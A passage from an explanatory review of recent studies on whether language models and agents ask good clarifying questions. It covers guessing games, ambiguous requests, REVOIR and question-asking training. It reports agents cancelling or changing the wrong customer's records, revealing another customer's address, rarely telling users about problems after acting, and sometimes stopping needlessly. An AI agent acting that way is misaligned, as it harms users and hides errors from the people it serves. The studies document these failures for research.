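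The same habit would matter with users, since a model that asks closed questions by default will rarely ask an open one like "What should happen to the old drafts?" But the game leaves out the main drawback of open questions, because the answering model replied at length without the effort or impatience a user might feel.

### Whether reasoning helps

*Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, January 2026) compared models with and without written reasoning in a game where the model had up to 30 yes-or-no questions to identify one of the world's 40 most populous cities. In half of the games the model could see which cities remained, and in the other half it had only the conversation so far. The table shows the results for two sizes of the model Qwen3. The larger one came in separate versions for reasoning and for answering directly.

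| Model | Remaining cities visible? | Won without reasoning | Won with reasoning | Average turns, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 77% | 100% | 16.0 and 8.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 8% | 94% | 29.6 and 15.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | Yes | 100% | 100% | 8.0 and 7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | No | 10% | 93% | 29.1 and 14.9 |

The differences are very large when the list of cities is hidden, but they overstate how much reasoning improved the questions. Identifying one city out of 40 takes 5.32 bits. Without reasoning or the list, Qwen3-8B gained an average of 4.95 bits per game, so its questions ruled out nearly every wrong city, yet it won only 8 per cent of games. To win, the model had to name the city, but its instructions included "Avoid questions that reveal the specific target". A model that followed this literally would have kept asking other questions until it ran out of turns.

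The extra turns also lowered its average information per turn to 0.17 bits, compared with 0.41 with reasoning. The larger model gained only 3.81 bits per game without reasoning when the cities were hidden, so its questions really were less effective. With the cities visible, reasoning raised the average from 0.42 to 0.65 bits per turn for the smaller model and from 0.70 to 0.78 for the larger one. Reasoning therefore probably helps models ask better questions, but by less than the win rates suggest.

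Pedrozo and colleagues also extracted the questions that each model had considered in its written reasoning before asking one. The models chose the best of these only 19 to 36 per cent of the time, where "best" means the question that would have eliminated the most cities given the true answer. The models didn't know that answer, so a low rate doesn't necessarily show poor judgement. With the cities visible, the best question gained between 1.1 and 1.4 bits on average, although no yes-or-no question can have an expected gain above 1 bit. A model that considers "Is it Tokyo?" but sensibly asks about Asia instead is counted as choosing badly whenever the answer is Tokyo.

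### Too few questions

A model also has to stop asking questions at the right point. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) introduced MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems with necessary facts removed. In the logic problems, models first had to say how many facts were missing, from none to four. They almost never answered "none", so they detected that something was missing. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. Random guessing would not produce this pattern, because two of the possible answers were too low and two were too high.

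Models also had trouble identifying which facts they needed. When two facts were missing, no model picked the right pair in more than 40 per cent of problems, and telling models how many to look for helped only a little.

In the full task, models asked for one fact at a time and decided for themselves when to answer. Some stopped much too early. In problems with three missing facts, Huang and colleagues rejected any answer a model gave before it had asked three questions. The share of games in which Qwen3-30B collected enough information rose from 28 to 53 per cent. GPT-5-mini, already at 86 per cent, did not clearly improve. Most models did nearly as well when they first found a relevant fact with their second question as when they found one with their first, so a poor first question did little harm if the model kept asking.

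The request about old drafts also leaves out two facts, what to do with the files and which files the user means. An agent that thinks only one fact is missing may ask "Should I delete the old drafts or move them to an archive?", hear "delete", and start deleting without finding out whether `costs_draft` counts. Real requests don't come with an exact number of missing facts, so the fourfold difference applies only to the puzzles, but an agent with the same tendency would still act too soon on a real request.

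### The last few candidates

MT-InfoSeek also includes games of Twenty Questions about animals, places, food and other things. Huang and colleagues estimated how much uncertainty remained after each answer. It fell quickly at first, as models asked broad questions that eliminated large groups. It then often levelled off while several plausible candidates were left. For weaker models, it levelled off sooner and at a higher level.

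Some slowing is unavoidable, because when only two equally likely candidates remain, a question can remove at most one bit of uncertainty. But a good player would keep reducing the uncertainty until none remained. In the game about cities, too, models gained less information per turn as fewer candidates remained.

Suppose the remaining animals are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Asking about gills singles out the shark and asking about feathers singles out the penguin, so either question amounts to naming one animal. "Does it lay eggs?" separates the penguin and turtle from the dolphin, but it has no clear answer for the shark, because some sharks lay eggs and others give birth to live young. The answering model in these games could reply "pass" when neither "yes" nor "no" was clearly right, and most models' later questions were more likely to get that reply than their earlier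 ones.

Asking good questions was only part of the task. Huang and colleagues gave several models the same completed conversations and asked them to name the answer, and some did much better than others. As in Battleship, some models had the information they needed but didn't use it.

The difficulty with close candidates matters for clarifying requests because a request, like the late stage of Twenty Questions, usually leaves only a few similar possibilities. "Clear out the old drafts" excludes almost everything an agent could do, and the remaining readings treat most of the files the same way. The agent would delete `report_draft_1` whether the user meant "delete all" or "delete only replaced versions". The two readings differ only on drafts that nothing has replaced, such as `costs_draft`. A broad question, such as whether the user wants a tidier folder, would get a "yes" under both.

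The hard part for the agent is noticing where the two readings differ. After that, it can easily write the question, "Should I also delete drafts that have no later version?" Huang and colleagues tested animals and objects rather than readings of a request, so it is a guess, though a reasonable one, that models would stall on readings too. Good results in the opening turns of a guessing game would not rule it out.

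### When nobody supplies the candidates

An agent has a harder task if it must think of the possible readings itself instead of starting with a list. *RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) studied this with a game in which a model reads the research problem from a published paper and tries to work out the paper's solution. It can ask 100 yes-or-no questions of another model that has read the paper. After every ten questions, it writes its best guess, which three models score from 1 to 10. Six models played three games on each of 200 papers.

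Most of the progress came in the first 30 questions. Three models then gained almost nothing from the other 70, two improved slowly, and only GPT-5.4 kept improving steadily.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 tended to get stuck on an idea after a "yes". In one game, DeepSeek learned that a method used statistics about a network's weights, then spent dozens of questions guessing which statistic, without asking whether the main idea was something else. Such variations on a confirmed idea made up 23 per cent of the two models' questions. This is the closest any of these games comes to the student who proposed 8-10-12 and then 14-16-18. But GPT-OSS-120B, which ended with a similar score, had the opposite problem of jumping to new ideas whatever the answer, so weak models don't all stick with a confirmed idea.

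Gao and colleagues also tested whether the weaker models had trouble thinking of good questions or recognising them. GPT-OSS-120B scored 4.16 after asking 30 questions on its own. Its score rose to 4.57 when it chose each question from four of its own suggestions, and to 5.20 when it chose from suggestions by four different models. A random choice from the same mixed suggestions scored only 4.43, so GPT-OSS-120B could recognise good questions but had trouble thinking of them. Generating several questions and keeping the best, which worked well in Battleship, helps less when none of them is about the right idea.

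### What the scores leave out

These games measure how well a question divides the candidates, not whether it favours a candidate the model already believes in. For a player who suspects a penguin, "Is it a penguin?" is confirming and "Is it something other than a penguin?" is disconfirming, but both score the same if the answers are reliable. The scores therefore can't show which version a model tends to choose.

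This remains true in Battleship even when the calculation allows for wrong answers, because it treats a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" as equally likely. The wording would affect the score only if the Spotter tended to say "yes", as users may.

Low scores are not evidence of confirmation bias either. When Llama-4-Scout asked a question that could teach it nothing, the answer could not favor any remaining arrangement of ships over another. More likely, the model had lost track of what it already knew.

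To detect a preference for confirming questions, researchers would also have to know which candidate the model favoured when it asked. Jhaveri and colleagues learned this by making models state a guess in every round.

Some systems do treat checking their favourite hypothesis as a separate task. *Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) describes one that starts from uncertain visual evidence and asks questions to choose among 33 hypotheses. At first it picks the question with the highest expected information gain for its cost. Once its confidence in one hypothesis passes a set level, it looks instead for a question whose answer would distinguish that favourite from the other 32, which it weights equally however improbable they seem. A hypothesis with a probability of one in a thousand has little effect on expected information gain, but the second method still takes it into account, which is useful if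 the system's confidence in its favourite was mistaken.

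## 2025 and 2026: what language models ask when a request is ambiguous

A player in a guessing game knows that something is hidden and that asking is the way to find it, but an assistant given an ambiguous request can pick a reading and continue without asking. The studies described here offer only indirect evidence on whether models ask confirming or disconfirming questions. The evidence consists of how often models ask, which questions the papers quote, and how well different ways of choosing a question work. None of the studies sorts models' questions into confirming, disconfirming, contrastive and open ones while also tracking which reading each model favoured.

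### Answering without asking

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA collection, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. In one test the models had to answer the questions, and in another they had to judge whether each was ambiguous. Another model, GPT-5-nano, checked whether the replies in the first test contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

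Most models recognised between 60 and 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions when they had to judge whether a question was ambiguous. When they had to answer instead, even the models that asked the most clarifying questions asked one in only about 5 per cent of their replies to ambiguous questions. Models asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages, although no passage can show which version of *Annie* the user meant.

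The gap is smaller than it looks, because several models also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent skill came from labelling questions ambiguous too often. The instructions also told the models to answer, which discouraged clarifying questions. The models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and included two versions each of Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5, were already old when the paper appeared in May 2026, so the 5 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate for current assistants.

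Su and Cardie also compared the kinds of ambiguity that models and people identified. Models too often attributed ambiguity to two things sharing a name, and too seldom to unclear scope, as in a question about where fighting took place in the First World War, where the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle. The request to clear out the old drafts is ambiguous in scope because the user may mean all of the drafts or only the replaced ones. A model that misses ambiguities of scope might ask which project folder the user means but never ask which drafts.

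*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that help people stay in control of their decisions, including asking clarifying questions. In each test of that behaviour, a simulated user's question lacks crucial information. A model loses four of its ten points if its clarifying questions miss the most important gap, whether or not they invite a "yes". Across all six behaviours, the models' support for human agency was low to moderate. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced user may know that a question is vague and still prefer a useful answer to a delay.

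### When the records show a second match

An agent that acts on a wrong reading can do more harm than a model that answers a question about *Annie* wrongly. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied actions that an agent could not undo. In one of its 16 tasks, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and the system holds two under that name. The researchers varied what the agent's search tool returned and counted how often the agent went ahead. They tested 36 earlier agents from many companies, running each 80 times per condition, and the three newest models available to them in October 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra.

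| What the search returned | Earlier agents that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two matches | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

An agent that saw the count could have opened the second reservation with one more search. Most earlier agents did so in fewer than half of their runs, and about three-quarters of the runs that skipped that search ended in a cancellation. The newest models always opened the second reservation when they saw the count, but when the tool returned one reservation and no warning, they had nothing to follow up and cancelled it.

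Zhao and colleagues measured whether an agent acted, so these figures do not show how often the agents asked a good question. An agent that stopped and reported a problem counts the same as one that asked which reservation the user meant. The note that other reservations might match also led the newest models to stop when they did not need to. They stopped nearly as often when there was only one reservation as when there were two.

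False statements by the user made the earlier agents less likely to act in some cases and more likely in others. In a second set of tasks, the user asked for an action on a record and added a claim about it, as in "delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty." The search result included a count of the folder's contents. Stating a false claim cut the rate of acting from 67 to 28 per cent among the 27 agents that usually acted when the claim was true, apparently because it gave them something to check. But when a user had two matching reservations and said there was only one, the rate of acting rose from 65 to 78 per cent among the 18 agents that acted reliably on a single match, even though the tool had reported two.

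So the earlier agents tested the user's claims about the record they had open, but tended to accept claims about records they hadn't opened. This resembles running positive tests without negative ones, because the mistake involved a case outside the agent's current idea of what the user meant. But the two sets of tasks differ in several other ways, including their wording and the actions involved.

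The same problem arose in longer conversations. Zhao and colleagues took 87 tasks from tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, and added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the one asking for help. The original lookup tool returned only the first match. When that match was the wrong customer, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth.

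Asking the user did not always help. The two newest models made 14 changes after raising a doubt about the account. Ten of these followed an answer that could not have identified the right customer, and none followed an answer that did. Both customers would say "yes" if an agent asked them to confirm their name and postcode, so that question is confirming in form and the answer cannot show which customer is speaking.

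A different lookup tool returned both customers with their house numbers partly hidden. Agents often asked the user to choose between the two addresses, and they revealed the other customer's street in nearly two-thirds of the conversations where this could happen. A contrastive question has to name its options, which is harmless when they come from the user's own folder but not when they are other people's data. The best tool Zhao and colleagues tried returned no account until the user gave a street that matched one, so agents had to ask an open question, "What is your street address?", and they never changed the wrong account. They completed 66.5 per cent of tasks with this tool, about the same as when there was only one customer. However, the simulated user always knew the address and told the truth.

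### The questions that models write

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) compared models' questions with people's at the same points in a conversation. It used 100 recorded dialogues from a Minecraft game in which players build with coloured blocks. One player, the Architect, could see the target structure but could not touch anything, and the other, the Builder, had to construct it from the Architect's instructions. The researchers gave each model the start of a dialogue and compared its reply with what the human player had done next. The models were Llama 2, 3.2 and 3.3 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, all well behind the most capable models of the time.

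The dialogues contained 218 confirmation questions and 182 other clarification questions. Builders commonly placed some blocks and then asked "like that?", which let the Architect correct them or move on. They also guessed what came next, as in "Are we repeating the pattern with orange and yellow?" People offer guesses for correction in the same way in ordinary conversation. None of the models asked "like that?" after acting or interrupted to predict the rest of the structure.

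Human Builders hardly ever asked about ambiguous words and usually just acted on one interpretation. Expert annotators had found 40 phrases that could refer to more than one thing, such as "the red end" of a row of blocks. For the 16 phrases that referred to something in the Minecraft world, no Builder asked which thing the Architect meant. Llama 3.3 asked a relevant question for five of those 16 phrases, DeepSeek-R1 for three, and Llama 2 for none. Adding an example of step-by-step reasoning to the prompt raised Llama 2's total to three.

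Models do sometimes check their guesses. Madge and colleagues quote six model questions from the dialogues. In two, the model asks the Architect to approve a single interpretation, such as that "the same thing on the other side" means a mirror image. In three, it offers alternatives, such as which of two positions is "the red end". In the last, it asks an open question about colour and adds a yes-or-no question about removing blocks. None of the six is disconfirming. But the researchers chose these examples to illustrate other points, so the proportions are weak evidence of how often models ask each kind of question.

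The set-up also affected when the models asked. As Builder, they had to ask a question whenever an instruction was potentially unclear, a rule that directs attention to the Architect's words rather than the finished work. People had no such rule, and could act first because blocks are easy to remove. Similarly, an agent can usefully ask "like that?" after moving `costs_draft` to an archive, because the move can be undone, but not after deleting it.

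Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, studied questions about goals a user had left out. They generated 500 planning problems about tasks such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. In each, a robot knew only some of the user's goals. The language model was given those goals, the robot's real situation, the user's mistaken picture of it, and the plan the user expected the robot to follow. The model had to work out all of the user's goals.

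Gemma 4, Qwen3.5, Mistral Small and Llama 3.3 never asked a question when instructed to name the goals. This is weak evidence about what they would do with a real user, because the instructions called for an answer. When three of them were instructed to ask questions, Mistral asked an average of six, Qwen four and Gemma two.

Sikes and Sreedharan sorted these questions by content. Some were directly about the user's goals, such as whether the robot should move all the packages or only some. Others were about mismatches between the goals and the plan, such as whether the user wanted an image of a certain object, since the plan included calibrating a camera for it. Over 80 per cent of Qwen's questions were about such mismatches. Asking about them is a sensible way to find a missing goal, because people put steps in a plan for a reason. But the questions were not sorted by form, so the group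 about goals includes both open questions about what the goals were and confirming questions about whether the model's intended answer was right.

The answers helped some models and not others. With one version of the instructions, Gemma named every goal and added no false ones in 42 per cent of block-stacking problems, up from 13 per cent. Qwen's success rate on the same measure fell from 52 to 37 per cent on problems about planetary rovers, partly because it began to add goals that the user didn't have. Another language model played the user. It often listed every goal outright, so even a vague question could get the whole answer, and it sometimes made false statements, which could mislead a model that had asked a good question.

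### Asking only when it beats acting

Models that rarely ask when left alone can do better with a procedure that makes them compare asking with acting. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, call theirs REVOIR. It estimates the value of information, the expected improvement in the outcome from hearing an answer. A language model carries out each step, with no extra training:

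1. The model lists several things the user might want. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the program turns the scores into weights that add up to one.
2. The model proposes an action and estimates how well it would satisfy each possible intent. The weighted average is the value of acting now.
3. The model writes several candidate questions. For each question, it imagines how a user with each intent would reply, updates the weights after that reply, and chooses an action again.
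4. The program averages the value of those later actions and subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the reply. It asks the best question if the result is higher than the value of acting now. Otherwise it acts.

In the project folder example, suppose the weights are 0.4 for "delete all", 0.3 for "archive all", 0.2 for "delete only replaced versions" and 0.1 for "list for review". The table gives invented scores, from 0 to 1, for how well each action would satisfy a user with each intent.

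| Action | User wants: delete all | Archive all | Delete only replaced | List for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Archive all | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Delete only replaced | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| List for review | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

Archiving has the highest weighted average, 0.67, which is the value of acting now. Suppose the agent instead asks, "Should I delete the old drafts or move them to an archive?" A user who wants an archive or a list will say so, and the agent can then score 1. A user with either of the other two intents will say "delete". The best action after that reply is to delete only the replaced drafts, which scores 0.80 on average. The expected score after asking is therefore 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.88, so the question is worth asking if the burden on the user is less than 0.21.

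REVOIR values each question as if the agent had to act right after the reply, so it can undervalue a question that helps only in combination with another.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences like non-dairy milk. With Llama 3.1 70B as its language model and other users' preferences in its prompt as examples, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences. An earlier model fine-tuned for these tasks satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50 per cent, so the examples account for roughly half of its lead. The version without examples still matched the preference satisfaction of an agent that always asked, with an eleventh as many questions.

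To find out whether it matters that REVOIR values outcomes and not just certainty, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a variant called REIGN. It follows the same steps but picks questions by expected information gain. They compared the two on ambiguous factual questions, where a simulated user had one meaning in mind and another model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. These are results for Llama 3.1 8B:

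| Method | Questions per conversation | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, shortest messages | 1.94 | 0.537 |
| REIGN, shortest messages | 1.96 | 0.526 |
| REVOIR, longest messages | 5.57 | 0.553 |
| REIGN, longest messages | 9.06 | 0.536 |
| Ordinary reasoning agent | 3.80 | 0.541 |
| Agent that saw the right answer | 0 | 0.619 |

The rows for REVOIR and REIGN differ in how many words the agent and user could write before the program counted a penalty. When the penalty was light, REIGN kept asking questions after the answers had stopped improving its score. But all the differences are small, and the ordinary agent did about as well as REVOIR with this model. The ordinary agent used a common method called ReAct, in which a model reasons in writing before each step and decides for itself whether to ask.

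With GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR clearly beat the ordinary agents, which asked very few questions. The researchers tested the ordinary agents at five levels of reasoning effort, and above "low" the agents almost stopped asking. Other reasoning models followed a similar pattern. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to improve their answers rather than to consider whether to ask the user.

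More reasoning sometimes makes a model more careful. When Zhao and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from under 10 per cent to over 90 per cent, and it rarely acted when there were two. In the building game, the reasoning models asked more relevant questions than plain Llama 2, but they had been instructed to ask. The three results are compatible if reasoning makes models more thorough at whatever they take the task to be, whether that is checking the records, writing an answer or finding unclear instructions.

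Some models answered every interpretation of a question instead of asking which one the user meant. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed actors from four versions. Its direct answers scored higher than its answers after clarification, because the scoring did not penalise length. Listing every answer may suit a user who can pick out the right one, but it doesn't work when an agent must choose between incompatible actions, such as deleting drafts or keeping them.

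### Acting as a way of asking

In one version of the factual task, the user could correct a wrong answer. An answer then works like the Builder's "like that?" because it presents a guess and lets the user object. REVOIR therefore adds the value of a possible correction to the value of acting. With the longest messages, it asked 2.58 questions per conversation instead of 5.57 and received 1.27 corrections, for a total of 3.85, and its answers were slightly better. With the shortest messages, the total rose slightly, from 1.94 to 2.24, because there were more corrections than questions avoided.

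The other methods did not make this trade. REIGN asked roughly as many questions as before and also received corrections. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, almost stopped asking questions when the user could correct it, with every method except REIGN.

The risk of relying on corrections depends on what the agent has done by the time the user replies. A wrong answer about a film does no lasting damage. In Zhao and colleagues' study, making an action reversible made agents more likely to act but not more open about it. The researchers gave 13 earlier agents a way to undo their changes. Twelve of them acted when the tool counted a second match, and 11 of those told the user about the problem in at most half of the runs in which they acted. A user who doesn't know about a second reservation has no reason to correct the agent.

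### Training models to ask

REVOIR simulates many replies before each decision. Two other methods try to train the model to ask useful questions by rewarding it for questions whose replies help.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to work alongside a larger agent. After each of the agent's tool calls, this "clarifier" can put a question to the user or stay silent. Its reward is the rise in the probability it gives to a written description of the user's true goal:

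reward = (log P(goal, given the question and reply) − log P(goal, without them)) / length of the goal

The clarifier gets zero reward for staying silent and can get a negative reward for a question that only adds confusing detail. The researchers trained it on retail tasks from tau-bench and tested it on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Averaged over five agents, success rose from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent, with 1.2 questions per task. An untrained clarifier more than four times as large asked 2.6 questions per task, and success was slightly lower than with no clarifier.

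With the clarifier, Qwen3-8B completed 17.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 15.4 per cent without it. The gain is modest partly because unclear requests were not the main cause of failure. The model completed only 18 per cent even when it had the user's full instructions from the start.

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a single model to decide both when to ask and what to ask. Their method, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to the one for a correct final answer. The first measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the correct answer. The second adds points for asking when a request is ambiguous, and subtracts points for not asking when it is ambiguous or asking when it is clear.

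They tested Qwen2.5-7B on 1,952 questions about financial tables and scored each answer by how closely its words matched the correct answer. The score was 0.795 after training with both rewards and 0.683 with neither. The model asked for clarification on about 87 per cent of the ambiguous questions, up from 9 per cent, but also on about 26 per cent of the clear ones, up from 4 per cent. Without the reward for asking at the right time, the model more often wrote a question and then answered it instead of waiting for the user.

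Li and colleagues give an example of what the training changed. A user asked for an "operating loss carryforward amount", and the table had figures for 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for more context, and the user repeated the request. The trained model asked "Which period are you asking about?" and the user gave the year. Both questions are open, but the trained model had identified that the year was missing.

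Both methods reward a question for the information in the reply, so they should discourage vague questions. But if every answer is truthful, they don't favour disconfirming questions over confirming ones, like the scores in guessing games. A model trained on truthful answers could learn to ask "You want them deleted?" without ever encountering a user who says "yes" by mistake.

### What simulated users may hide

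In nearly all of this work, a language model plays the user, working from a description of what that user wants. This lets researchers run thousands of conversations, but their instructions to that model partly determine which questions look good. Deng and colleagues found that an overly helpful simulated user revealed the goal in reply to almost any question, so the model being trained to ask questions could earn rewards without learning to ask anything specific. They therefore trained it with a stricter simulated user that disclosed information only if the question was specific and relevant.

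Nguyen-Hien and colleagues told their simulated user to answer each clarifying question in one sentence, using only the background it had, and to say the question was irrelevant if the background held no answer. Real users may not have thought about `costs_draft`, and they often add a correction when they say "no".

In the folder example, with the same weights and scores as before, the contrastive question had a value of 0.88 before costs. The table shows the value of asking "Should I delete all the old drafts?" instead, for three kinds of user.

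| How users reply to the confirming question | Value |
|---|---|
| Truthfully, with a bare "yes" or "no" | 0.83 |
| Truthfully, and a "no" comes with the right answer | 1.00 |
| As above, but 30% of those who should say "no" say "yes" | 0.84 |

The contrastive question is better for the first and third kinds of user, and the confirming question is better for the second, assuming that replies to the contrastive question stay the same. A simulation in which users never volunteer corrections would make confirming questions look worse than they are, and one in which users never acquiesce would make them look better. A benchmark could therefore rank either question higher, depending on a line in the simulated user's instructions.

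None of these studies measures how often its simulated user wrongly says "yes" to a clarifying question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues came closest, with an inattentive simulated user that gave replies like "Just go with your best guess" a fifth of the time. REVOIR still did well, even though its own model of the user did not include such replies. But unlike those replies, which the agent can recognize as uninformative, a mistaken "yes" looks exactly like a real one.

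They also checked the simulated user against people. Nine volunteers from a university read recorded conversations, with a note of what the user had meant, and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. The volunteers agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 conversations. The simulated user rejected 18 answers, and the volunteers would have accepted ten of them, which accounts for most of the disagreements. Six of those ten answers looked satisfactory but conflicted with the meaning in the note.

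The sample is small, and the volunteers were playing a part instead of asking about something they needed. Still, the result suggests that people object less often than simulated users do, even when they have the intended meaning in front of them. An agent that acted first and relied on the user to object would not have learned of those six mistakes.
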